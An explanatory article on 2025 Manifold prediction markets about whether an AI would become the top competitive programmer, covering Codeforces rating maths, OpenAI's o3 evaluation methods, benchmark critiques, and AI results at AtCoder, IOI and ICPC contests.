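# Manifold markets on whether an AI would be the world's top competitive programmer by the end of 2025

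## Altman's forecast, the Manifold questions and the Codeforces rating

In competitive programming, contestants write programs to solve set problems within a time limit, and a computer grades the results. Codeforces, one of the main sites for these contests, ranks contestants by a rating similar to those used in chess. In 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on whether an AI would overtake the best human competitors before the end of the year.

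The forecast most closely tied to these bets came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. He made it on 3 February 2025 at a question-and-answer session at the University of Tokyo, where he appeared with Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer. *UTokyo hosts OpenAI's Sam Altman for talk event with students* (University of Tokyo, 2025) describes the session, and the centre that hosted it counted 36 students (UTokyo GlobE, 2025). Neither account includes the forecast, which spread through video clips of the talk.

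Altman said that OpenAI's first reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers) was about the millionth-best competitive programmer in the world. A later model reached the top 10,000, and o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024, ranked 175th. "I think our internal benchmark is now around 50," Altman added, "and maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year."

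Altman hedged the forecast with "I think" and "maybe", and it was about ranks on OpenAI's own internal test. He did not promise that an AI would enter public contests, and he gave no rating for the model ranked around 50th. The forecast was also narrower than a claim about programming in general. In the same talk, Altman said that the new way of training models did not improve them at everything, and that a lot of research remained before OpenAI would have a coding agent, a system that does software work on its own.

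### How a Manifold question works

Any Manifold user can write a question, set the resolution criteria (the terms that decide which answer pays out) and open it to bets. The creator then decides how it resolves. In *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*, James, one of the founders, presented this openness as the point of the site; older prediction markets had a central team that chose the questions. The pages of the two questions that matter most here also carried a notice that Manifold managed and resolved them, so the site backed the ruling, at least on paper.

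Traders bet in mana (Ṁ), and newcomers start with Ṁ1,000. At a market price of 68%, a "yes" share costs about Ṁ0.68 and pays Ṁ1 if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the true chance at 80% expects to gain Ṁ0.12 per share and so has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. The price is therefore a running estimate of the probability, weighted by how much mana people will risk on their opinions. When few people trade, a single small bet can move the price a lot.

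Even Manifold's users disagree about how much weight such a number deserves. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* was written by someone who had used the site for about 400 days in a row and valued it mainly as "a weird form of social media".

### The Codeforces rating

Codeforces changes a contestant's rating after each rated round according to where that person placed. MikeMirzayanov, as the site's founder Mike Mirzayanov signs his posts, introduced the system as very close to Elo, the method that chess uses. The ratings of two contestants fix the probability that one of them finishes above the other. For contestants A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, it is:

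P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two contestants with equal Codeforces ratings each have a 50% chance of placing above the other. A 200-point lead raises the stronger contestant's chance to about 76%, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 91%. A commenter on ellr's Codeforces blog calculates a chance of roughly a quarter for ratings of 1600 and 1400, but mistakenly gives it as the 1600-rated contestant's chance of placing higher instead of the 1400-rated contestant's.

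An entrant rated 2724, about o3's level, would be 1,261 points below a human rated 3985, the highest human rating at the end of 2024. Dividing that gap by 400 gives 3.15, and 10 to the power 3.15 is about 1,420, so the weaker entrant would finish ahead about once in 1,400 contests. No two people compete against each other that often, so the formula is an extrapolation at such distances, but it gives an idea of how far o3 was from the top.

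Codeforces uses the same formula to update ratings. Before a round, it calculates each contestant's expected place by adding one to the sum of the probabilities that each other contestant will finish higher. Before one round in 2015, tourist had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7. After the round, the system averages the contestant's expected and actual places, finds the rating that would have made this average the expected place, and moves the contestant's rating halfway there. A contestant therefore needs more than one excellent round to reach the top, and has to keep beating an expected place that rises with the rating.

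Near the top of the Codeforces leaderboard, a small difference in rank can mean a large difference in rating. On 30 January 2025, four days before Altman spoke, the leaderboard beside a Codeforces forum post, *Deepseek Threat?*, showed jiangly in first place at 3898 and maroonrk in tenth at 3379. By the rating formula, the tenth-placed contestant would beat the leader about once in 21 contests. A program in 50th place, where Altman put the internal model, would have needed at least 519 more points to lead that table.

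### What each question asked

Stephen McAleese's Manifold question, *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*, compared the best human rating at the end of 2024, 3985, with o3's 2727. It would resolve yes if an AI lab "announces and verifies" a Codeforces rating greater than 3985 by 31 December 2025. McAleese did not specify what verifying meant or whether the lab could do it alone. The terms also did not require an account that competed live. OpenAI had estimated o3's rating by running the model on past contests, so a later simulated rating would presumably have counted.

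A user called Bayesian asked for a number instead of a yes or no. In Manifold's *Top score on codeforces by an AI model*, traders bet on which of seven bands, from below 2750 up to 4000 and over, would contain the best score that any AI had at the end of 2025. Under the terms, any reliable source would do, meaning one that seemed not to be lying, and the model did not have to be publicly available. An announcement about the kind of internal OpenAI model Altman was speaking of could therefore settle the question if it included a rating. If it said only that the model was "number one", the resolver would have had to work out which band that meant.

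A user called Patrik had set much stricter conditions in the Manifold question *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* To qualify, an agent had to be fully automated, read the problems and submit its solutions through Codeforces' own interface, and use at most $80 worth of resources per contest. Patrik wanted to rule out brute-force computing on a scale comparable to a large team of people. The agent's rating would be the one on the site or the median from its last five contests.

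The dispute over past contests came up in the comments on Patrik's page. One trader pointed out that AI systems with nearly perfect scores on old problems often solved none of the new ones, presumably because the old problems and their solutions were in the training data. Someone replied that ideally only true participation should count, which excluded virtual entries, where a person takes a past contest under the original time limit. A lab could therefore meet McAleese's or Bayesian's terms with a simulated rating, but not Patrik's.

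Patrik's prices also need a different reading, because each year's answer pays out at the percentage of people rated below the best qualifying agent. Under a clarification added on 21 June 2025, a year with no qualifying agent would resolve to 0%. On 12 July the answer for 2025 stood at 45%, with 59% for 2026 and 68% for 2027. Eleven people had traded a total of Ṁ8,675. If o3 really was 175th in the world, almost every contestant was already below it, so 45% makes little sense as an estimate of how good AI was. It seems to reflect doubt that anyone would enter a cheap, automated agent.

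### A fixed bar and a moving first place

McAleese's title refers to superhuman performance, and Altman spoke of number one, but a rating above 3985 and first place on the leaderboard are different achievements. The 3985 figure was one contestant's rating on 31 December 2024. By 30 January 2025 the top rating had dropped to jiangly's 3898. In February tourist led with 3856, and jiangly had fallen to 3747. Some time after July, Benq led with 3792.

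An AI rated 3900 would have ranked above every human on the February table, but McAleese's question would still have resolved no because it required a rating above 3985. An AI at that level would have been clearly better than the February leader, since by the rating formula an entrant at 3985 beats one at 3856 in about 68% of contests. Conversely, if a human had reached 4050 during the year, an AI at 4000 would have satisfied both McAleese's and Bayesian's questions while ranking second.

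One Manifold question, "AI is #1 competitive coder in CodeForces by EOY2025?", was about first place. It appears in Accrue's *Mr Beastly*, an outside site's list of the questions that a user of that name created. It drew 47 traders and about Ṁ6,000 in bets, and its last price was 4%. It is worded more like Altman's forecast than any of the other questions are, but Accrue gives no opening date, so it is unclear whether Altman prompted it.

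The other three questions were open before Altman spoke in Tokyo, so none of them can have been a response to him. McAleese's was trading on 9 January 2025, more than three weeks before the event. Bayesian's was open by 31 January, when a link to it appeared on McAleese's page. Patrik's is older than both, since the comments on it were a year old by April 2025. All three questions grew out of earlier progress, which for McAleese and Bayesian was OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024.

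Manifold's question *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* certainly opened after the remark. It refers to a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, and concerns coding ability by January 2027. On 12 April the question's creator clarified that success at contest problems would not be enough. An AI agent would have to be able to replace any human developer in all their technical work, from designing a system's architecture to monitoring it, except for work specific to AI research. Traders put the probability at 30% that day, far below the probabilities they gave for a record Codeforces rating.

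### The prices and the money behind them

The probability on McAleese's question rose and fell over the first half of the year. In early April, traders gave the top band in Bayesian's question a probability of about two-thirds or slightly more.

| Source and date (2025) | McAleese: above 3985 | Bayesian: 4000 or over | Traders and volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 9 January | 69% | – | McAleese: 3 traders, Ṁ72 |
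| Manifold, 31 January | 42% | – | McAleese: 6 traders, Ṁ184 |
| Manifold, 4 April | 68% | 66% | Bayesian: 28 traders, Ṁ7,054 |
| Manifold, 5 April | 68% | 69% | Bayesian: 28 traders, Ṁ7,306 |
| Manifold, 12 April | 68% | 72% | Bayesian: 28 traders, Ṁ7,362 |
| Manifold, 12 July | 25% | – | McAleese: 25 traders, Ṁ2,269 |

The January prices reflect very little trading. The price fell from 69% to 42% with only three more traders and Ṁ112 of bets, and the total volume by the end of the month was less than a fifth of the mana Manifold gives a new user. The rise to 68% by April is consistent with Altman's remark having encouraged traders, but the two prices are two months apart, and OpenAI published more about o3 in that time. The fall to 25% by July involved more traders and more mana, so it is a better guide to what traders thought.

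On 12 April, traders gave a 72% chance to a rating of 4000 or over and a 68% chance to McAleese's threshold, a rating above 3985. On equal terms, McAleese's price should have been slightly higher, since any rating of 4000 or over is also above 3985. The difference should have been small because 15 points matter little (by the formula, an entrant rated 4000 beats one rated 3985 in 52% of contests).

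The different terms could explain the gap. Bayesian would accept any credible report, while McAleese wanted a lab to announce and verify the figure. A trader who expected OpenAI to claim a rating without much proof had good reason to prefer Bayesian's question at the same price.

But the prices of the preceding days point to thin trading. On 4 April they were in the right order, with Bayesian's market at 66% and McAleese's at 68%. Nobody changed the terms over the following week, and McAleese's price was 68% on all three dates. Bayesian's rose to 69% on Ṁ252 of trading and then to 72% on Ṁ56, with no new trader joining.

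In a busier market, somebody would have closed the gap. On 12 April, a trader could buy "yes" on McAleese's question at Ṁ0.68 and "no" on Bayesian's top band at Ṁ0.28. If the two questions resolved on the same evidence, the pair would pay at least Ṁ1 for an outlay of Ṁ0.96. That is a profit of about 4% in play money after more than eight months, and the trader's own bets would have reduced it. Both bets could also have lost, if OpenAI had announced a rating of 4000 that satisfied Bayesian's terms but not McAleese's verification requirement. The difference in terms therefore gave traders a reason not to trade on the gap, even if a few small bets had created it.

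A related Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal*, also got little attention. It was about the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. A commenter complained that nobody on the site had noticed o3's gold-medal result until about a month after OpenAI published it.

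## o3's Codeforces results and the arguments for yes and for no

When OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, its head of research, Mark Chen, said the model's Codeforces rating was about 2727. Chen's own best rating, on a comparable site, was about 2500. According to Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a transcript of the livestream, o3's rating was for its highest-compute setting. OpenAI published its method the following February in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which reports a rating of 2724 for an early version of o3.

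### How OpenAI estimated the rating

OpenAI simulated 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024. All of them included Division 1, the division for the strongest contestants, and took place after the cut-off for o3's training data. The researchers also searched for signs that o3 had seen the problems in training and found none.

For each problem, o3 produced 1,162 attempts, or samples. A trained scoring function ranked them, and o3 could submit ten. If any of the ten passed all the tests, the problem counted as solved.

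The ranking helped a lot on problem 1919 E, from a January 2024 contest. Only 6 of the 1,162 samples were correct, so ten samples picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time. With the ranking, o3 solved the problem after one failed submission. The ranking worked less well on problem 2002 F1, where 12 samples were correct but o3 failed eight times before submitting one of them. On 2006 E, four samples were correct, but none ranked in the top ten.

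Codeforces also gives more points for faster solutions, and a model can work on every problem at once. To reduce o3's speed advantage, OpenAI gave it the median score of the humans who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed submissions. These scores determined o3's place in each contest, and OpenAI estimated its rating as the one that made those places most likely. The estimate would have been higher if OpenAI had used o3's real thinking times and assumed enough computers to work on every problem at once.

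Before OpenAI explained any of this, the Codeforces user raoxj had raised a good objection, that speed could inflate a model's rating. In *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, raoxj (2024) calculated what a model would have to solve to perform at 2727 if it answered within the first minute. In one Division 1 round, it would have needed only to solve the first two problems and have an 83% chance of solving the third, rated 2100. raoxj concluded that o3's problem-solving might be closer to that of a human rated 2200 to 2300.

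The February paper largely answers this, because o3 got no credit for being faster than the median human solver. Its results for individual problems also show o3 solving much harder ones than raoxj expected. Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as people, and a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating. Grouped by rating, the results are:

| Problem rating | Problems | Solved by o3 |
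|---|---|---|
| Below 2500 | 60 | 57 |
| 2500 to 2900 | 18 | 13 |
| 3000 to 3400 | 14 | 3 |
| 3500 | 10 | 0 |

### The case for yes

The Codeforces ratings of OpenAI's models had risen quickly. In the company's simulations, GPT-4o, which lacked the new reasoning training, had a rating of 808. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 1258, and o1 reached 1673. OpenAI then gave o1 extra training on programming problems and a hand-built system for choosing which programs to submit. This version, o1-ioi, reached 2214. o3 reached 2724 without the hand-built system.

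OpenAI had announced o1 by mid-September 2024. Its models' rating rose from 1673 then to 2727 on 20 December, a gain of 1,054 points in about 14 weeks. At that pace, an OpenAI model would have passed 3985 in April 2025. A more cautious calculation starts from o1-ioi's 2214, which reduces the gain to 513 points and moves the date to August. Even at about two-thirds of that slower pace, a model would have reached 3985 by the end of the year.

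Each of these calculations draws a line through only two points. The earlier models reveal little about progress per month, because OpenAI published the ratings of o1-preview, o1 and o1-ioi at about the same time. A Codeforces thread that sberens started that September shows this for the last two. The starting point is uncertain too, because in December Chen gave o1's rating as about 1891 instead of 1673. Users in a thread by Qingyu guessed that OpenAI had let o1 use more computing power. The calculations also assume that gaining a point is no harder at 3500 than at 2000.

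A better argument for yes was how OpenAI had made its progress. It trained these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The paper compares o3 with o1-ioi on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). o1-ioi competed under the same conditions as the human contestants. It wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on 256 test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs. It scored 213 out of 600 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average.

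OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six olympiad problems, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to write. o3 had also learned in training to check a fast program by comparing its output with that of a slower, more reliable one. The test was retrospective and used a newer version of o3 than the Codeforces simulation did, but the olympiad took place after that version's training cut-off.

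If more training could replace so much hand-built engineering, OpenAI could expect further gains from additional training alone. But o3's Codeforces rating still depended on some outside help, in the form of 1,162 samples per problem and a function to rank them.

OpenAI also had information that traders lacked. Altman had spoken of an internal model ranked around 50th, and Weil made a similar forecast in a podcast before o3's release. Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* reports his reasoning that o3 ranked 175th and the successors OpenAI was starting to train were already better, so AI would probably pass humans on the competitive coding benchmark in 2025. Weil put o1 at about 1,000th in the world, while Altman had placed the model between OpenAI's first reasoning model and o3 in the top 10,000, so the ranks were rough even inside OpenAI.

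Some support came from outside the company. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) compared models with the medal thresholds of past IOIs and International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals, a contest for university teams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3, reached silver level at the IOI and gold level at the ICPC finals. Medal level is still far below first place. According to a post quoted in thezvi's *o3 oh my*, the median IOI gold medallist has a Codeforces rating of 2469, about 1,500 points below McAleese's threshold.

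### The case for no

o3 needed another 1,258 points, and it had few easy problems left to gain them from. It had already solved 57 of the 60 problems rated below 2500. Nearly all further progress therefore had to come from harder problems, where o3's results were much weaker.

The sample counts in OpenAI's paper suggest that o3 failed on the hardest problems more because it couldn't solve them than because it chose the wrong program to submit. It failed on 21 of the 24 problems rated 3000 or above. On 18 of those 21, none of the 1,162 samples was correct, so a perfect ranking function would have solved only three more. This also weakened the argument from reinforcement learning. If a model never solves a problem, training has no correct answer to reinforce, so progress on the hardest problems has to come indirectly, from what the model learns on easier ones.

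The best humans solved more than 85% of the problems in the same contests, by OpenAI's count, while o3 solved 73 of 102, or 72%. The top human rating could also rise. On 20 January, jiangly briefly held a rating of 4038, the highest anyone had ever reached (warmingcium, 2025, *Congratulations*).

No AI had come close to this in live contests. In *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?*, RyanBeck (2024) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about a single win, which is much easier than holding the top rating. They gave it a 1% chance, and the question resolved no.

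The answers to the questions depended on what labs disclosed as well as on how good their models were. Under McAleese's terms, the answer was no unless a lab announced a rating. By late 2025, a lab might have preferred to report results on other tests or to keep its best model's abilities private. A trader could therefore expect OpenAI to build a good enough model and still reasonably bet on no.

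Some people also doubted what OpenAI said. In Qingyu's thread, one user who had paid for o1 accused the company of lying about the model's rating, and another had seen o1 fail on many of the second-easiest problems in Division 2 rounds. After the Tokyo talk, one commenter wrote that Altman says whatever is advantageous and that what he says is sometimes true, but conceded that claims that could be shown to be false were still rare. However, the paper's problem-by-problem results are hard to reconcile with an invented rating.

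### The limits of simulated ratings

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) had already used a simulated rating for an earlier program-writing system, and OpenAI took its allowance of ten submissions from that work. The AlphaCode researchers could reproduce human contestants' ratings to within 15 points, but they called their system's rating only an estimate because the system had not competed live.

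Later research found much larger errors. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran five models on Codeforces contests from 2025. Submitting the failed programs before the correct one, instead of after it, lowered one model's rating in a single contest by 394 points. Rerunning another model on the same eight contests changed its average rating by 349 points. Ratings also differed by up to 1,122 points depending on the division, although some of that may be chance because there were only two contests per division. DeepSeek revised its published rating for its R1 model from 2029 to 1530.

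Results also vary widely between contests. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a single model performed above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved nothing. If a model's results had a standard deviation of 400 points between contests, averaging over 12 contests would reduce the standard error to about 115. An error of that size could not have closed a gap of 1,258 points, but it could easily have put a model near the top above or below 3985.

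### Two independent tests in 2025

*CodeElo*, released in January 2025, tested models on 54 contests. It allowed each model eight attempts per problem and submitted the programs to Codeforces, where the site's hidden tests judged them. OpenAI's o1-mini did best with a rating of 1578, and QwQ, an open model from Alibaba, reached 1261. The study did not include o3, so it could neither confirm nor refute o3's reported 2727, but it showed that the models outsiders could test were far from the top.

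In June, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng et al., 2025) introduced a harder test. It used 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests, collected as the contests took place, before solutions appeared online. Medallists from programming olympiads labelled the problems and examined the models' mistakes. In the main test, each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, so it could not run its own code. The researchers calculated ratings from the difficulty of the problems solved, so models gained nothing from speed.

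| Model | Easy (up to 2000) | Medium (2001 to 3000) | Hard (above 3000) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |

OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini, about 600 points above the best result here. The researchers traced much of the difference to the number of attempts. Allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the rating of o4-mini at its medium setting from 1793 to 2334. They attributed the remaining 400 or so points to tools, which let a model compile its program, run the examples and check its output against a slower program's, but they did not measure this directly.

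*LiveCodeBench Pro* did not test the full o3 either. OpenAI's sample counts explain most of the difference between the paper's 0% on hard problems and o3's three successes on problems rated 3000 and above. Only about 1.2% of o3's samples on the 24 problems in that range were correct, so with a single attempt at each, it would probably have solved none.

The medallists' labels help explain the failures. Models did well on problems that a known technique or a long derivation could solve, and badly on those that depended on spotting something new about the problem. Most models' ratings fell below 1500 on several types of problem that needed such an insight. o4-mini-high's rating also fell to about 1500 on interactive problems, where a program has to exchange messages with the judge. OpenAI had left out one contest because it had an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade, which may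 have raised o3's rating slightly.

The models did worse on the newest contests. o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to around 1900, and the researchers suggested that organisers might be choosing problems that models find hard, to discourage cheating. If so, a simulation on older contests would overstate how well a model would do in a live contest. The weakness on problems that need an insight did not last. In 2026 an OpenAI system beat every human finalist in an AtCoder contest known for such problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

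### Where the two sides parted

Both sides could accept 2727 as a fair estimate of o3's rating and still disagree about the rest of 2025. Under the rating formula, going from 2727 to 3985 meant multiplying the odds of beating a given opponent by about 1,400. The rise from o1 to o3 had multiplied them by more than 400 in 14 weeks, so the target looked reachable to anyone who expected training to keep improving models at a similar rate. But none of the more than 11,000 samples for the ten hardest problems was correct, which was a reason to expect a slowdown.

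The next model's results on those hardest problems would have been the most useful evidence. If even a few of its samples had been correct, the ranking function could have selected them and training could have reinforced them. Altman gave no such results with his "around 50", so traders had to decide how much to trust the rank alone.

They also disagreed about what should count as reaching the top. *LiveCodeBench Pro* estimates that ignoring the time a contestant needs adds 200 to 300 points to a rating. So a lab could have raised a model's rating from about 3750 to 3985 by using its real thinking times, and McAleese's terms did not rule this out. Patrik's terms limited the cost to $80 per contest. o4-mini-high cost about $0.10 per attempt in the *LiveCodeBench Pro* test, so 1,162 attempts at a single problem would have cost about $122.

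Several users in Qingyu's thread would accept only results from a live contest. One suggested that Codeforces let OpenAI's accounts take part unrated. That would have given a model real placings against humans on new problems, but no official rating, so someone would still have had to estimate one.

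## The July 2025 AtCoder final and the other contests of 2025

On 16 July 2025, OpenAI entered the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a live contest among some of the world's best programmers. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site separate from Codeforces, holds the finals in Tokyo every year. In a heuristic contest, nobody can find the perfect answer in the time available, so the program with the best score wins.

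AtCoder (2025) invited the top performers of its 2024 season to the final and announced a "Humans vs AI" exhibition match alongside it. OpenAI sponsored the event and supplied the AI. A commenter on the announcement asked whether the company would send a model it already sold or the "top 50" internal model Altman had spoken of in Tokyo. OpenAI did not say which model it used.

### Robots, walls and group commands

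The final had a single problem, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*. Each test case puts between 10 and 100 robots on a 30-by-30 grid with some walls, and gives every robot a destination. Before anything moves, the program can add more walls and divide the robots into groups. It then gives commands one at a time, each moving either one robot or a whole group by one cell in a chosen direction. In a group command, any robot blocked by a wall or another robot stays where it is. The aim is to get every robot to its destination in as few commands as possible.

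Two random cells on this grid are about 20 steps apart on average, so moving 100 robots one by one would take around 2,000 commands. Group commands can greatly reduce that number, but the robots in a group have different destinations, so a command that moves one closer to its destination may move another further away. An added wall can hold one robot in place while the others move on. Standard route-finding algorithms find the shortest path for one robot but do not choose walls and groups that suit 100 robots at once, although a reader of Tom's Hardware's *Human programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* (2025) thought they would easily solve the problem.

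Contestants did not work out the moves by hand. They wrote a program that had two seconds to plan the moves for each randomly generated case. A plan's score, where lower is better, was:

score = number of commands + 100 × (total distance of the robots from their destinations at the end)

For each case, AtCoder then gave the best program a billion points and every other program a billion multiplied by the best score and divided by its own. If the best plan took 200 commands, a program whose plan took 220 received about 909 million points.

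The contest ran from 9:00 to 19:00. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), contestants could resubmit without penalty but had to wait five minutes between submissions, which allowed about 120 in ten hours. The standings during the contest used 50 test cases. The final ranking used 2,000 cases and counted only each contestant's last submission. AtCoder had put a checksum of the file for those 2,000 cases in the problem statement so that anyone could confirm afterwards that it had not changed them, a useful safeguard because the contest's sponsor was also competing.

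### How Psyho won

The winner was Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho and once worked at OpenAI on its system for playing the video game Dota 2. The AI worked without human help for all ten hours. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, it started strongly, briefly lost the lead and caught up before Psyho overtook it at the last moment. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the AI led for most of the contest.

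Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Psyho and 1,654,675,725,406 for the AI, a 9.5% lead for Psyho. Each of the 2,000 cases was worth up to a billion points, so Psyho received 90.6% of the two trillion available and the AI 82.7%. Psyho's program was therefore usually closer to the best than the AI's was, though it was not the best on every case.

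On the 50 provisional cases, Psyho's lead had been only 5.5%. It may have grown by chance, since 50 cases are a small sample. The AI may also have tuned its program too closely to the cases it got feedback on during the contest, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

The AI finished ahead of either ten or eleven finalists, depending on the report. AtCoder (2025) listed 12 finalists the day before the contest, and Understanding AI reported that Psyho beat 11 other humans. The University of Warsaw (2025), where Psyho studied, counted 11 participants, and heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) puts the AI ahead of ten humans in a field of twelve. The AI's second place was unofficial because AtCoder kept separate standings for the exhibition match. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) lists terry_u16 as the runner-up of the 2025 final.

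After the contest, Psyho wrote "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)" and added that he had slept about ten hours in three days. He said the AI's close score had pushed him to give everything, and that it was easy to imagine a different problem on which AI would beat humans by a wide margin. Yoichi Iwata, who runs AtCoder's heuristic contests, thought the AI was excellent at raw optimisation but "fell short of human creativity". An OpenAI spokesperson said that, as far as the company knew, the result was "the first top-3 placement in a premier coding/math contest".

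### What second place meant for the forecasts

Four days before the final, traders on the Manifold market "Would AI beat humans at AtCoder Grand Finals (16 July 2025)" put the chance at 25%. It is unclear from the title whether the AI had to beat every human or only most of them. If it had to win the contest, the answer was no, but 25% was still a reasonable estimate because the AI led for most of the day and lost only near the end.

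The result gave some support to the case for yes on the Codeforces questions, because an AI working without help beat all but one of the finalists, who had qualified through a full season of contests. The problem was new and the contest was live, so the AI could not have seen the solution in training. Simulated ratings were often criticized because that was possible. The AI's second place on a single problem is also weak evidence that Psyho was better in general, and Psyho said the order could have been different on another problem.

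But a heuristic contest suits AI in ways that a Codeforces round does not. The Japanese company Sakana AI had entered its system, ALE-Agent, in two ordinary AtCoder heuristic contests that spring. It placed 154th in the first and 21st in the second, each with about 1,000 human contestants. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* attributes much of the better result to speed. A person might revise a program a dozen times at most in a four-hour contest, while an AI can make about 100 revisions, and ALE-Agent also generated hundreds or thousands of candidate solutions.

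Trying many versions works well when each one receives a score. If a change to the robot program saves three commands, the AI can see the improvement and build on it. On Codeforces, a program has to pass all the tests, and a failed one tells the AI much less about how to improve it. o3 had this problem with the hardest Codeforces problems, where none of its many samples was correct. An AI could therefore become very good at heuristic contests without getting much better at those problems.

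The length of the final somewhat weakens this objection. Sakana AI found that fast revision helped most in short contests, and that ALE-Agent struggled in two-week contests. The ten-hour final gave the human finalists much more time to think and experiment than the four-hour contests did, and the AI still beat nearly all of them.

Computing power also makes it hard to compare the AI with the humans. According to heise online, everyone worked on identical hardware from AtCoder. That presumably refers to the machines that ran the submitted programs, because OpenAI would have needed far more powerful ones to run its model. Psyho wrote his program in an ordinary code editor with basic autocomplete.

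None of this could have settled the Codeforces questions directly. AtCoder did not rate the final, so even a win would not have given the AI a rating on any site.

### The algorithm final OpenAI did not enter

The World Tour Finals' algorithm division, held the next day, was a better test of Altman's forecast because its problems, like those on Codeforces, have exact solutions, and a program has to be both correct and fast. Contestants had five hours to solve five problems (AtCoder, 2025).

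OpenAI sponsored this final too but did not compete in it. According to Understanding AI, this was because OpenAI's 2025 models were not good enough for the algorithm division. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* (2025) mentions the sponsorship but no match against an AI, whereas *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) prominently announces one.

This was bad news for anyone betting on yes. OpenAI was already at the event with a system ready to compete, but it entered only the contest that rewards gradual improvement. AtCoder did not restrict AI use in an online copy of the algorithm final, but it hid the standings, so there was no public ranking to show how an AI would have done.

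### Sixth at the International Olympiad in Informatics

In August, OpenAI entered the online AI track of the 2025 IOI. Its system came first among the AI entrants, and its score would have placed it sixth among the 330 human contestants. It had the same five-hour time limit and 50-submission cap as the humans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025).

A year earlier, OpenAI's specially trained o1-ioi had reached only the 49th percentile under contest conditions. The 2025 system reached the 98th percentile, though none of its models had been trained for the IOI. It combined several general-purpose models, mainly the one that had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and used another model and a simple rule to choose which programs to submit. This strengthened one of the best arguments for betting on yes, that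 general training could replace hand-built engineering. It was also a live result, unlike o3's gold-level score on the 2024 problems.

Sixth place was far above the threshold for Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, which resolved yes. An AI had to perform at the level of about the top 30 humans, within a human contestant's time limit but with unlimited computing power.

The result was much weaker evidence about whether an AI was the world's best programmer. Five school pupils scored higher, and the IOI excludes the adults and university students who hold many of the top Codeforces ratings. The system also combined multiple models with a selection step, so its score does not show what one model could do alone.

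### A perfect score at the ICPC World Finals

The strongest result of 2025 came in September at the ICPC World Finals in Baku, where OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 (ICPC, 2025), the last of them two minutes before the five-hour contest ended. The University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University solved ten each, and no other team among the 139 solved more than nine.

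OpenAI said its system worked under the same conditions as the students. The system received the same PDF of the problems, had five hours, and submitted its programs to an official ICPC judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). An OpenAI researcher later confirmed to the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that the system could run and test its code but had no internet access.

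Two models, GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model, wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5, which was already publicly available, solved 11 problems, each on the first submission. The experimental model solved the hardest problem on the ninth attempt. OpenAI's system made 20 submissions for 12 problems, compared with St. Petersburg's 21 for 11. ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems solved and uses time and failed attempts only to break ties, so OpenAI would have won even if it had been slow.

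Google also took part with an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The model competed remotely under the organisers' guidance, started ten minutes after the students and had the same five hours. It solved ten problems, which would have placed it between second and fourth, depending on its times. One of them was problem C, which no human team solved.

Both AI systems solved problem C, which is striking because public models had solved none of the hard problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro* only three months earlier. Unlike those models, though, the ICPC systems could test their code, and OpenAI's could choose among many candidates. None of the 139 student teams solved problem C, but they made only four submissions for it. Most probably ran out of time or decided to work on something else, so their failure doesn't show that the problem was exceptionally hard.

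For the first time in 2025, an AI had beaten every human contestant in a major contest with exact solutions. That contest was much closer to what Codeforces measures than the AtCoder final was, and someone who read Altman's "number one" loosely could reasonably have said the forecast had come true.

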